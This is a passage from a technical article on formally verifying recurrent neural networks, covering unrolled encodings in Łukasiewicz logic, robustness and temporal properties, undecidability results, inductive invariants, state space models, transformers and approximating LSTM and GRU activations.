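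The maxima follow from one another. At each step, a neuron's maximum is its bias, plus its positive input weights, plus each positive recurrent weight multiplied by the corresponding maximum from the previous step (or 0 if the total is negative). Consider a network with a single hidden neuron:

h_t = ReLU(x_t + 2h_{t−1}).

Its maxima are 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, or 2ᵗ − 1 at step t. The normalised neurons for the first three steps are:

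- u1 = TId(x1)
- u2 = TId(1/3·x2 + 2/3·u1)
- u3 = TId(1/7·x3 + 6/7·u2)

For the inputs 0.5 and 0.2, the original network gives h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0.2 + 1 = 1.2. The normalised network gives u1 = 0.5 and u2 = 0.4, and multiplying u2 by 3, the maximum of h2, gives 1.2 again.

The maximum at step 100 is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, but it has only 100 binary digits. As in a deep feedforward network, the values may grow exponentially, but their number of digits grows only linearly. The total number of digits over all steps grows roughly with the square of k, so the encoding remains polynomial in size.

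Unlike in Preto's construction, the weights now change from step to step, so one has to translate the hidden layer separately for each step instead of copying it. Exact arithmetic also becomes more important, because from step 64 the maxima in the example no longer fit in a signed 64-bit integer, and Preto and Finger's program stores numbers in fixed-width machine types. If the recurrent weight were 1/2 instead of 2, the maxima would stay below 2 and this problem would be much smaller.

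### No verified recurrent network yet

Preto's paper describes the construction and the two-unit example but contains no implementation, trained network or verified property. In their July 2026 overview, Preto and Finger still call the recurrent results preliminary.

Writing the formulas is probably feasible, since a network with 50 hidden neurons, unrolled for ten steps, has only as many neurons as the largest feedforward networks that Preto and Finger translated. How long a solver for the logic would take is unknown, as it is for those feedforward networks.

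### Verifiers that unroll the network directly

Other researchers had already verified unrolled networks without Łukasiewicz logic. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, unrolled ReLU recurrent networks and gave the resulting constraints to a MILP solver. They knew of no earlier method for verifying recurrent networks.

The test network had 16 hidden units, and its task was to keep a pendulum upright by pushing it left or right. Its inputs at each step were the pendulum's angle and speed of rotation. The property to verify was that after n steps the pendulum leans no more than a given angle to the left. For three steps and an angle of π/70 (about 0.045) radians, the tool found a counterexample in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the network keeps pushing it left until the angle is −0.046. An engineer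 can use such a trace to see what to correct in further training.

Akintunde and colleagues compared two ways of unrolling a recurrent network into a layered one. In the layered network, extra neurons carry each later input forward to the step that uses it. The first method multiplies all inputs by their weights at the start, so each input carried forward occupies 16 neurons, one per hidden unit. The second carries forward the input's two original numbers. For eight steps, the first method produced 11,130 variables and the second 4,970. The solver took between 240 and 693 seconds with the first and about 0.7 seconds with the second, although one seven-step test with the second took 32 seconds. Preto's encoding doesn't need the extra neurons, because a formula for step 8 can use the input variables for step 8 directly.

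The pendulum tool also unrolls the network again for every action, so it repeats the first seven steps for the eighth action. Hosseini and Lomuscio replaced this with a more efficient MILP encoding in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) first computes bounds on all values, then uses them to remove case splits before calling the MILP solver.

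That paper compares the three methods on a network that lands a simulated spacecraft and has two recurrent layers of 32 units. The property to be verified is that the craft's tilt stays within a limit after a given number of steps. The 2019 tool took more than two hours for five steps and exceeded the 10,000-second time limit for six or more. For ten steps, the second method took between 1,392 and 2,242 seconds, and the newest took between 396 and 554. Better encodings and bounds therefore doubled the feasible sequence length, but only from five steps to ten.

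A verifier can handle longer sequences if it is allowed to leave some problems undecided. In *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, Lin and Hong (2026) pass linear bounds through the unrolled network and split only a few neurons, chosen by their estimated influence on the result. They tested networks with 16 to 128 hidden units on images cut into 8 to 32 pieces and on pen strokes with 30 to 45 steps. Each test checks robustness around one given sequence, with a separate limit on the perturbation at each step.

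Splitting helped less as the sequences became longer. For ReLU networks with 64 hidden units, the bounds alone could not prove robustness for any of the 50 images once the perturbation was large enough. At the perturbation where this first happened, splitting still proved robustness for 32 images with 8 steps but only 12 with 32 steps. Errors in the bounds pass from one step to the next, and a fixed number of splits removes a smaller share of them when there are more steps. The network may still be robust on images where the proof failed.

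In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, Zhang and Xu (2026) compute the exact set of states that a ReLU system can reach after a given number of steps. They can also work backwards from a set of dangerous states to find the starting points that lead there. They say the method avoids unrolling, but the description of the set still gains a yes-or-no variable whenever a neuron could be either on or off. A user can limit the number of these variables to keep the sets manageable, but the result is then less precise.

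| Work | Recurrent network | Steps | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akintunde and colleagues | 16 units | up to 8 | exact |
| Hosseini and colleagues | two layers of 32 units | up to 10 | exact |
| Lin and Hong | 16 to 128 units | 8 to 45 | proof or no answer |
| Preto | 2 units, by hand | 2 | exact encoding, no solver run |

The rows are not directly comparable because in the first two, the network's actions influence its next inputs, whereas Lin and Hong test variations of a recorded sequence. The rows still show that an exact solver for the logic would have to handle a few dozen hidden units over about ten steps to match existing tools.

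### Which properties to state

Preto leaves the choice of critical properties for recurrent networks to future research. Reachability and robustness carry over directly if one treats the whole sequence as a single long input, but many useful properties concern the order of events.

Akintunde and colleagues use two patterns. One says that a condition holds after k steps, the other that a second condition becomes true within k steps and the first holds until then. Hosseini and colleagues allow any combination of "always", "eventually" and "until". For a fixed number of steps, Łukasiewicz logic can express these patterns too. The encoding needs a copy of the output neuron at every step, with outputs Y1, …, Yk. The formula

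(Z_{1/2} → Y1) ∨ … ∨ (Z_{1/2} → Yk)

then has the value 1 exactly when the network answers Yes at some step. With ∧ instead of ∨, it requires the answer Yes at every step.

An alarm, for example, should perhaps stay on once it has been triggered. To check this between steps t and t + 1, one adds the premise Z_{1/2} → Y_t to the side conditions and tests the conclusion Z_{1/2} → Y_{t+1}. Preto's example network has this property because its score never falls. The fading version lacks it, because if its first two inputs are 1 and 0, the score falls from 1/2 to 1/4 and the alarm turns off.

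One might also require the network to respond to repeated warnings, for example by answering Yes whenever the first input has been at least 1/2 for two steps in a row. Preto's network meets this requirement, since the two inputs contribute at least 1/4 each. The fading version does not, because the inputs 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of only 0.375. So the version that tolerates small errors better is also slower to react, which a proof of robustness alone would not show.

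The premises should also exclude sequences that can't occur. A room's temperature doesn't jump from the lowest to the highest value within a minute, but an encoding without further premises allows it. The formulas

¬X_{t+1} ⊕ X_t ⊕ Z_{1/8} and ¬X_t ⊕ X_{t+1} ⊕ Z_{1/8}

limit the change between neighbouring readings to 1/8. If the network controls a machine, its next input depends on its last action. One can then link each input to the previous input and output by formulas for the machine's behaviour, provided that this behaviour is piecewise linear or has a good piecewise linear approximation.

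### Why a small change may not be a word

Small perturbations make sense for measurements, which always contain some noise. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, verified networks that classify speech and motion-sensor data, where such noise is realistic. Text is different because its vocabulary is finite. A vocabulary of 50,000 words maps to 50,000 points in a space with perhaps hundreds of dimensions, and almost all points in that space represent no word.

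Suppose Preto's network rates reviews, and the first number in a word's embedding is 0.8 for "good", 0.5 for "fine" and 0.1 for "poor". The review "good good" scores 0.8. For two words, perturbations of up to 1/4 are safe, so the answer stays Yes as long as the first number for each word is at least 0.55. The proof covers infinitely many vectors, but it doesn't cover any change of wording, because "fine" and "poor" are both below 0.55. Replacing one "good" with "poor" lowers the score to 0.45 and changes the answer to No.

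A failed test can be just as misleading. Perturbations of up to 0.32 can lower both inputs to 0.48, which gives the answer No, but no word has that value. The only other word within that range is "fine", and even "fine fine" scores 0.5, still a Yes.

For text, it makes more sense to specify which words may replace which. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, do this for state-space models, a newer kind of sequence model. For each word, they take up to eight neighbours from a set of embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms together, then find the smallest box that contains the word and its neighbours. A proof for these boxes covers every combination of substitutions. For ten words with eight neighbours each, that is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, texts. The boxes also contain vectors between the words, so false alarms remain possible.

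Łukasiewicz logic can list the permitted words exactly. In the example, the premise

(A_t ↔ 4Z_{1/5}) ∨ (A_t ↔ Z_{1/2})

allows only "good" and "fine" at step t. With this premise for both steps, the solver would confirm that all four possible reviews get the answer Yes. For real embeddings, each word needs one equation per dimension, joined by ∧. Nine words with 300 dimensions take 2,700 equations at every position in the text, and the solver has to consider nine choices there. The list avoids false alarms from vectors that aren't words, but it makes the search harder. Someone also has to decide which substitutions preserve the meaning, since the logic only compares the numbers.

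## Sequences of any length

The unrolled encoding covers sequences of one chosen length, so a proof for ten steps does not cover an eleventh. A monitoring system that runs for months needs a guarantee for every length. A single formula for all lengths would be convenient, even if it were long.

The fading network from the previous section shows a first obstacle. It starts from 0 and computes n_t = n_{t−1}/2 + a_t/2, which is its score. If all inputs are 1, the score after k steps is 1 − 2⁻ᵏ. Over all lengths, the network therefore reaches every score from 0 up to, but not including, 1. No formula with side conditions has exactly these scores as its possible values, because the possible values of such a formula always form a closed set, and a closed set that contains every number between 0 and 1 also contains 1.

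A formula could still be used to answer a simpler question, such as whether the score ever reaches 3/4. Even this is impossible for recurrent networks in general, because they can carry out any computation.

### A stack in one number

In *On the Computational Power of Neural Nets* (1992; journal version 1995), Siegelmann and Sontag proved that recurrent networks with rational weights and the truncated identity as activation function can simulate every Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. The simulation takes linear time, and a single network of about 1,000 neurons can run any program. Later constructions needed only 25 neurons.

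A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Two stacks can replace the tape, one for the symbols to the left of the current position and one for the rest. A stack is a list that allows symbols to be added or removed only at the top. The network has a fixed number of neurons, so each stack has to fit into one hidden value even though it can grow without limit.

One suitable code writes the stack as a fraction in base 4, top symbol first, with the digit 1 for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. The stack 1, 0, 1 becomes

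q = 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

Every stack operation is then a truncated linear function:

- TId(4q) is 0 if the stack is empty and 1 otherwise.
- TId(4q − 2) is the top symbol.
- q/4 + 1/4 adds the symbol 0 on top, and q/4 + 3/4 adds the symbol 1.
- 4q − 2·top − 1 removes the top symbol of a non-empty stack.

For q = 55/64, the sum 4q − 2 is about 1.44, so the top symbol is 1. Removing it gives 55/16 − 3 = 7/16, which is 1/4 + 3/16, the code for the stack 0, 1.

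The code leaves a gap between the values of stacks with different top symbols, so a neuron with fixed weights can read the top symbol. If the top symbol is 0, q is at least 1/4 and below 1/2, and if it is 1, q is at least 3/4. With ordinary binary digits, the stack 1 and a long stack 0, 1, 1, 1, … would have almost the same value, and the neuron could not reliably tell them apart.

### What follows for Preto's networks

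The networks of Siegelmann and Sontag follow the equation x⁺ = σ(Ax + bu + c), where x is the list of hidden values, u is the input and σ is the truncated identity. Preto's simple recurrent networks also have a hidden layer that feeds back into itself, but without the biases c. Their hidden values start at 0, and the solver can choose any inputs from [0,1]. The simulation needs the constants 1/4 and 3/4 to add a symbol to a stack, so it doesn't carry over directly. What this implies for Preto's networks depends on which inputs are allowed.

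Suppose first that one input must equal 1 at every step. Its weights then act as biases, and the network can detect its first step because its memory is still 0. The simulation works again, so whether the score ever reaches 1 is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers this question correctly for every network. If this is the only input, the sequence length is the only unknown.

Text is a more natural case. With one-hot inputs, each letter or word has its own input, and at every step exactly one input is 1 and the others are 0. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that for such inputs it is undecidable whether a simple recurrent network gives some text a score of at least 1/2. The networks in that proof use ReLU in the hidden layer, a smooth output function, a bias of −1 and a non-zero starting state, so the theorem doesn't directly cover Preto's networks. The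 version below removes these differences with a small change. It is derived from Bollig's proof and is not itself a published result.

It starts from Post's correspondence problem, which is undecidable. Given a list of pairs of binary strings, one has to decide whether some sequence of pairs, with repetitions allowed, produces the same string from its first members as from its second members. For example, if the letter α stands for the pair (11, 1) and β for (1, 11), the sequence αβ produces 111 both ways. We can assume that every string begins with 1.

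The fading network already stores a sequence of 0s and 1s in this fashion. The inputs 1, 0, 1 give the values 1/2, 1/4 and 5/8, and 5/8 is 0.101 in binary, with the latest digit first. For Post's problem, let r be the number that stores the string from the first members and s the number for the second members. Reading α appends 11 to the first string, so r should become r/4 + 3/4. Reading β appends 1, so r should become r/2 + 1/2. With the inputs a for α and b for β, two neurons whose values add up to r do this:

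- rα becomes TId((rα + rβ)/4 + 3/4·a − b)
- rβ becomes TId((rα + rβ)/2 + 1/2·b − a)

When the letter is α, the term −a sets the second neuron to 0, and the first neuron holds the new number. Two more neurons do the same for s. A fifth neuron computes TId(a + b), which is 1 after every letter. The output neuron uses this value as the constant 1 in TId((r − s + 1)/2).

| Letters read | r | s | Score |
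|---|---|---|---|
| α | 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| αβ | 7/8 | 7/8 | 1/2 |

The score is exactly 1/2 if and only if the two strings agree. The same construction works for any list of pairs, without biases and with a memory that starts at 0. For one-hot inputs, it is therefore undecidable whether a network of Preto's kind ever reaches exactly a given score. Adding a letter that marks the end of the text extends the argument to reaching at least a given score.

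For the same reason, no algorithm can turn every such network into one propositional formula that is satisfiable exactly when some sequence reaches the score. If one could, a solver for Łukasiewicz logic could decide the Post correspondence problem, which is undecidable.

### Freely chosen inputs

When the solver may choose any inputs from [0,1], the reachable scores for each length form an interval that starts at 0, because the score is continuous and a sequence of zeros scores 0. Zeros added to the start of a sequence leave the memory at 0 and don't change the final score, so the interval never shrinks as the length grows. Reachability over all lengths therefore depends only on the least upper bound of all scores and whether some sequence reaches it. For the fading network, this bound is 1 and no sequence reaches it. Preto's original example, which adds up half of each first input, reaches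 1 in two steps.

The network for Post's problem does not help here, because it scores 0 for a zero input and 5/8 for the letter α. Some input in between therefore scores exactly 1/2, whether or not the strings ever match.

Bollig's theorem and the simulation of Turing machines leave open whether reachability is decidable for free inputs. Undecidability is plausible, since a network could add up how far its inputs are from one-hot and subtract the total from its score, so that only proper letters lead to a high score. But without biases it has no fixed 1 to compare the inputs with, and a proof would have to show that no series of small deviations raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it.

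In all these cases, a program can still search for counterexamples by unrolling the network for one step, then two, then three, and calling a solver each time. If some sequence reaches the score, the program eventually finds it. If none does, the program runs forever, and no algorithm can prove in every such case that no sequence reaches the score.

The argument requires fractional weights. If all weights are whole numbers and all inputs are 0 or 1, the truncated identity keeps every hidden value at 0 or 1. A network with d hidden neurons then has at most 2ᵈ states, and a program can explore them all. A recurrent version of Leandro's Łukasiewicz neural networks would belong to this class.

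ReLU values can grow without limit, and *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that reachability is undecidable for a ReLU network in a feedback loop, even with whole-number weights and a single starting point. This holds even for networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, or with a single hidden layer if the number of inputs and outputs isn't fixed. The paper also gives a search that finds the target if it is reachable but may run forever if it isn't.

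### Invariants that hold at every step

An inductive invariant is a condition on the memory that holds at the start and, if it holds at one step, also holds at the next. By induction, it holds at every step. If it also excludes the unwanted scores, the property holds for sequences of any length.

Łukasiewicz logic can check such an invariant with formulas of fixed size, because the check involves only one step of the network. Preto doesn't use invariants, but the encoding of a single step supplies everything needed. In Preto's two-unit example, the first hidden value m never leaves 0, and the formula ¬M, which has the value 1 exactly when m is 0, is an invariant. It holds at the start, and if M⁺ stands for the next value and B for the second input, then

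¬M and M⁺ ↔ M ⊖ B together entail ¬M⁺,

because max(0, 0 − b) is 0.

Robustness needs an invariant that relates two copies of the memory. For the fading network, such an invariant confirms in a single step that perturbations of up to 1/4 are safe for scores of at least 3/4. Let N be the memory for the original sequence and N′ the memory for the perturbed one. A suitable invariant is

N → N′ ⊕ Z_{1/4},

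which means n ≤ n′ + 1/4. Both memories start at 0, so it holds at first. If it holds before a step, then

n/2 + a/2 ≤ (n′ + 1/4)/2 + (a′ + 1/4)/2 = n′/2 + a′/2 + 1/4,

so it holds afterwards, and a score of at least 3/4 never falls below 1/2. For the network that adds up its inputs without fading, no invariant can prove such a result, because its safe perturbation shrinks towards 0 as sequences get longer.

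Finding invariants is harder than checking them. In *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, Jacoby, Barrett and Katz automate the search for invariants in ReLU networks. They turn the memory into ordinary inputs, use the invariant to constrain these inputs, and add one input for the time step t. The resulting feedforward network has one more neuron than the recurrent one, regardless of sequence length.

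Their small example is h_t = ReLU(x_t + h_{t−1}), with inputs between −3 and 3. They want to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps. The invariant is that the memory before step t, h_{t−1}, is at most 3(t − 1). This holds at the first step, where the memory is 0. If it holds before step t, the new value is at most 3 + 3(t − 1) = 3t, which is the bound for the next step. The output at step 5 is therefore at most 15.

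All their invariants consist of a lower and an upper bound that change linearly with t. For a single memory unit, binary search finds the slope of the upper bound. The slope is too small if the proposed bound isn't an invariant, and too large if the bound is an invariant but doesn't prove the property. When a layer has several units, their bounds depend on each other, so a MILP solver proposes all the slopes together. The verifier Marabou then checks the result.

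Jacoby and colleagues tested the method on six networks that identify a speaker among 20 people. Each network had about 220 neurons, with one or two recurrent layers of two to eight memory units each. The researchers chose 25 inputs, repeated each for 2 to 20 steps, and allowed a perturbation of 0.01 at every step. Each of the 2,850 tests checked whether the second most likely speaker could overtake the first, which is weaker than checking full robustness because another speaker could also overtake the first.

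The tool proved 1,919 cases, or 67%, with a median time of 5.39 seconds and a maximum of 5,701. The other 931 remained undecided. On a smaller network, it solved a problem with 180 steps in 2.5 seconds, while the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues had not finished after 24 hours.

These results still cover only bounded lengths, since every test sets a maximum number of steps. A bound that grows with t eventually becomes too weak to prove any fixed limit on the output. The tool also proved fewer cases for longer sequences, because the linear bounds kept growing while the actual values usually didn't. A guarantee for every length requires bounds that don't depend on t, as in the fading network. Networks with the truncated identity have an advantage because all their hidden values stay between 0 and 1 from the start.

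Some true claims of the form "no one-hot sequence scores exactly 1/2" have no inductive invariant expressible in Łukasiewicz logic, however long the formula, so no search for invariants can always succeed. If every such claim had an invariant, a program could alternate between trying longer sequences and trying longer formulas. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the program would decide Post's problem, which is undecidable.

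### Extracting a finite automaton

Another approach replaces the network with a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them as it reads letters. Programs can check an automaton for sequences of all lengths at once because its states eventually repeat. To extract an automaton from a network, researchers typically run the network on sample sequences, group similar hidden values into states, and record which letters lead from one state to another.

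For the fading network with inputs 0 and 1, a two-state automaton gives exactly the network's answers. The network's memory always stays below 1, so the input 0 takes it below 1/2 and the input 1 takes it to at least 1/2. One state represents the memory values below 1/2 and the other represents the rest, and the answer is Yes when the latest input is 1. A proof about this automaton also holds for the network because the argument covers every memory value in each group, not only the values in a sample.

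An automaton built from samples alone can be wrong. Suppose the network that adds up half of each first input receives only the inputs 0 and 1/100. It needs 100 non-zero inputs before it answers Yes. If all sample sequences have at most 50 steps, the network answers No every time, and the simplest automaton that fits the sample has one state and always answers No. We can easily prove that this automaton never answers Yes, but the network answers Yes at step 100 if every input is 1/100.

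A property that holds for all runs of the automaton also holds for the network, provided the automaton includes every transition that the network can make. If the fading network may also receive the input 0.9, a memory below 1/2 can be followed by one on either side of 1/2, so the automaton needs both transitions. A counterexample found in the automaton, however, may follow a path that the network never takes.

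Some networks have no exact finite automaton. The network for Post's problem, for example, has to store ever longer strings, which a finite automaton cannot do. A finite automaton can track the acceptance probability of the probabilistic automaton Bollig describes, because that probability only takes the values 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Checking whether a given automaton and a network agree on all one-hot sequences is also undecidable in general. If it were decidable, one could find out whether a network ever answers Yes by comparing it with an automaton that always answers No.

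### Finite precision

Real computers store each value in a fixed number of bits, so every deployed recurrent network is a finite automaton. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* that a network with D hidden units of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states. The stack stored in one number takes two bits per symbol, so a 64-bit floating-point number, which has 53 significant bits, can hold at most 26 symbols exactly.

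Finite precision makes reachability decidable. The shortest sequence that leads to a given answer never visits the same state twice, so it has at most 2^(kD) steps. Even 50 units with 8 bits each have 2⁴⁰⁰ states (about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰), so unrolling the network that far is impossible. A search can save memory by storing only the current state, here 400 bits, and trying one input after another, but it may still take astronomically long.

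The finite automaton also differs from the network that the Łukasiewicz formulas describe. With exact fractions, the fading network's score never reaches 1, but in 64-bit arithmetic, with all inputs equal to 1, it rounds to exactly 1 at step 54. For sequences of unlimited length, the margin for rounding must also cover errors that accumulate from step to step.

Rounding is discontinuous, so no formula with a continuous truth function can express it for all real numbers. One could represent each bit by a variable restricted to 0 and 1, but then classical logic would be enough.

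### State space models

State space models process sequences with a recurrence that is linear in the memory:

h_t = gate(x_t)·h_{t−1} + inc(x_t).

A feedforward network then computes the output of each layer from h_t and x_t. In time-invariant models, the gate is the same matrix at every step. In diagonal models, it may depend on the input but scales each memory value separately. In *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, Alsmann and Lange (2025) study whether such a model accepts at least one input sequence, which is the reachability question for one particular output.

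They prove that the problem is undecidable for both kinds of model. Their proof uses Minsky machines, simple computers with two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for 0. The input sequence lists the steps of a supposed computation, and the model checks it. One layer keeps the counters by adding 1 or −1. The next layer has to recall the previous step, for which it uses

h_t = h_{t−1}/4 + x_t.

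As with the stack, dividing by 4 shifts the older digits and leaves room between them, so a small ReLU network can read the previous digit. A last layer counts rule violations. The model accepts exactly the computations that end in the final state without a violation. The problem remains undecidable if the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, since that many bits are enough to store the counters.

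The problem becomes decidable when the number of bits per value is fixed. Alsmann and Lange show that if a model with L layers, d dimensions and b bits per value accepts any sequence, it accepts one of at most 2^(2Ldb) steps. For diagonal models, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. This holds even with only six bits. For time-invariant models, the known upper and lower bounds do not match.

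### Transformers

Transformers, the models behind most chatbots, have no memory that passes from step to step. They use attention, which computes a weighted average over other positions for each position in the text. An encoder is a transformer that reads a whole text and outputs one value. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. The problem is undecidable if attention selects only the positions with the highest score and the model has sufficiently expressive information about positions. It remains undecidable with logarithmic precision, as it does for state space models.

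The table compares the two kinds of model. NEXPTIME resembles NP but allows proposed solutions of exponential length. The notation used for a length limit matters because a limit of 1,000,000 takes only 20 binary digits to write, while the sequence may have a million entries.

| Restriction | State space models | Transformer encoders |
|---|---|---|
| None | undecidable | undecidable |
| Precision logarithmic in the length | undecidable | undecidable |
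| Length limit, measured by the number of steps | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Length limit, measured by its binary digits | PSPACE-hard for diagonal models, in NEXPTIME | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Fixed number of bits per value | PSPACE-complete for diagonal models | decidable but NEXPTIME-hard |

Later work found undecidability in much simpler transformers. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proves it for transformers with two layers of softmax attention, the smooth kind used in practice, and no information about positions. Such a transformer can check polynomial equations between the numbers of times that different words occur. Deciding whether it accepts any text is therefore as hard as deciding whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved undecidable. The case of a single softmax layer was still open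 in September 2026, according to *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026). That paper also shows that verification remains hard when both length and precision are limited. Proving that a transformer never gives a certain output is then coNP-complete, even with two attention layers, one attention head in each and no feedforward layers.

Bergsträßer and colleagues explain why transformers can be so hard to verify, using a simplified model in which each position attends to exactly one other. Some small transformers of this kind accept only texts whose length is doubly exponential in the size of the model, and an equivalent recurrent network would have to be exponentially larger. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts at least one text is EXPSPACE-complete, so it takes exponential memory in the worst case. A recurrent network of the same size may therefore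 be easier to verify, but it may also be unable to compute everything the transformer can.

Transformers that write intermediate steps before they answer have even more computing power. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) proves that these transformers can simulate any Turing machine, provided their attention uses relative positions. It is then undecidable whether such a model ever reaches a final answer, even for a single fixed input. The result assumes an unlimited number of intermediate steps, which deployed systems don't allow.

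### Temporal logic with many truth values

Temporal logic can describe sequences of any length with a short formula, using operators such as "next", "always" and "until". Alsmann and Lange translate a two-valued temporal logic into state space models to prove how hard these models are to verify. They compute "not" as 1 − x and "and" as max(0, x + y − 1), which are the truth functions of ¬ and ⊙ in Łukasiewicz logic, restricted to the values 0 and 1. The model reads the sequence backwards, so "next" refers to the step it has just processed. "Until" needs a gate that depends on the input, so the proof covers only diagonal models.

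None of the verification methods described above uses a many-valued logic with temporal operators or fixed points, which define a value by a repeated rule. Such a logic would suit recurrent networks well. If ○ stands for "at the next step", the fading network's rule needs only one formula under "always",

○N ↔ Z ⊕ ○W,

where Z is half of N and W is half of the input. Adding "eventually, the score is at least 3/4" would express reachability for all lengths at once. But the same language could describe the network for Post's problem, including the requirement that its inputs are one-hot. Satisfiability would therefore be undecidable, and a solver would have to restrict the formulas or leave some of them undecided.

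## Gated networks and smooth activation functions

The recurrent networks encoded so far multiply their memory by fixed weights. The fading network, for example, halves its memory at every step. A gated network computes a new factor from each input, so it can hold a value for many steps and then erase it. The two standard designs are the LSTM (long short-term memory), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), which Kyunghyun Cho and colleagues introduced in 2014.

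Both designs use two smooth activation functions. The sigmoid, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), rises from 0 to 1, and tanh(s) = 2σ(2s) − 1 rises from −1 to 1. An LSTM carries two lists of numbers from step to step, the hidden state h and the cell state c:

- forget gate: f_t = σ(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f)
- input gate: i_t = σ(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t−1} + b_i)
- output gate: o_t = σ(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t−1} + b_o)
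- candidate: g_t = tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t−1} + b_g)
- cell state: c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · g_t
- hidden state: h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

The dot multiplies two lists entry by entry. If the old cell state is 0.5, the forget gate is 0.9, the input gate is 0.5 and the candidate is 0.4, then the new cell state is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65.

A GRU has only a hidden state:

- update gate: z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t−1} + b_z)
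- reset gate: r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t−1} + b_r)
- candidate: n_t = tanh(W_n x_t + U_n(r_t · h_{t−1}) + b_n)
- hidden state: h_t = (1 − z_t) · h_{t−1} + z_t · n_t

The encoding fails for these equations because the sigmoid and tanh are curved, and because the gates multiply two values that both depend on the inputs, such as f_t and c_{t−1}. Multiplying them is not a linear operation, as multiplying by a fixed weight would be.

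### Why side conditions do not help

Side conditions made fractional weights possible, but they don't make products possible. Suppose a formula with finitely many side conditions represented xy on [0,1]². Once we fix whether each ⊕ reaches its cap, only linear equations and inequalities remain. The satisfying valuations therefore form finitely many polytopes, which are flat-sided bodies such as segments and polygons. They remain finitely many polytopes if we keep only the coordinates for x, y and the value of the formula. Together these polytopes would have to form the graph of xy, which is impossible because that graph is curved.

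For inputs with x = y, this graph is the parabola x². Each polytope contains the whole segment between any two of its points, but a segment between two points of a parabola leaves the parabola. So each polytope can contain at most one point of the parabola, and finitely many points can't cover every x from 0 to 1. The same argument rules out the sigmoid and tanh, whose graphs also contain no straight segment.

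Curved functions cause difficulty inside the network, but a sigmoid used only in the output neuron does not. Because the sigmoid is increasing, a score of at least 1/2 means the weighted sum s is at least 0, and a score of at least 3/4 means s is at least ln 3, or about 1.0986. One can therefore state the property for s, scaled to fit between 0 and 1, and round ln 3 down to 1.09 so that the premise covers slightly more inputs than necessary.

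### Approximating the curves

The sigmoid can be approximated with 18 linear pieces by joining its values at the whole numbers from −8 to 8 with straight lines and keeping the approximation constant outside this range. On an interval of width w, the line differs from the sigmoid by at most w²/8 times the sigmoid's largest second derivative, which is about 0.096. Halving the width therefore divides this error bound by four.

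| Approximation of σ(s) | Pieces | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| TId(s/5 + 1/2) | 3 | 0.076 |
| lines of width 1 | 18 | 0.012 |
| lines of width 1/2 | 34 | 0.003 |
| lines of width 1/4 | 66 | 0.0008 |

The existing encoding can express all of these. The version with 18 pieces is σ(−8) plus the sum of

(σ(j + 1) − σ(j)) · TId(s − j)

for j from −8 to 7. Each term is a fixed weight times a truncated linear function. The weights are irrational, so one has to round them to fractions, which adds a tiny error. For tanh, whose values can be negative, the logic can store (tanh(s) + 1)/2, which equals σ(2s).

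Products reduce to squares:

xy = ((x + y)/2)² − (|x − y|/2)².

The second square contains half the score of the running classifier. With lines of width 1/8, the approximation of each square is too large by at most 1/256, so the product is off by at most 1/256 in either direction. The hat function from the section on translation keeps the formulas short. If H1 is the hat function of x, H2 the hat function of H1 and so on, then x² is approximately

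x − H1/4 − H2/16 − H3/64.

These three levels give the eight lines. Each further level doubles the number of lines and divides the error by four, so ten levels bring the error below 1/4,000,000. Naming the intermediate results in side conditions makes the formulas grow only with the number of levels.

The solver still has to determine which linear piece applies for each activation. An LSTM computes five activation functions and three products for each unit at each time step, so 32 units over seven steps require 1,120 activations. With 16 sloping pieces per activation, the encoding needs 17,920 truncated linear functions, not counting the products. Preto and Finger's largest test had 500 hidden neurons.

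### How the error builds up

An error at one step carries over to the next through the memory. In a recurrent neuron h_t = σ(w·h_{t−1} + x_t) with a positive weight w, an error e in the memory h_{t−1} becomes at most (w/4)·e in h_t, because the sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4. Approximating the sigmoid with 18 pieces adds a new error of at most 0.012 at each step.

| Recurrent weight w | Error bound after 10 steps | Error bound after 100 steps |
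|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.36 | astronomically large |

All values lie between 0 and 1, so a bound above 1 is useless.

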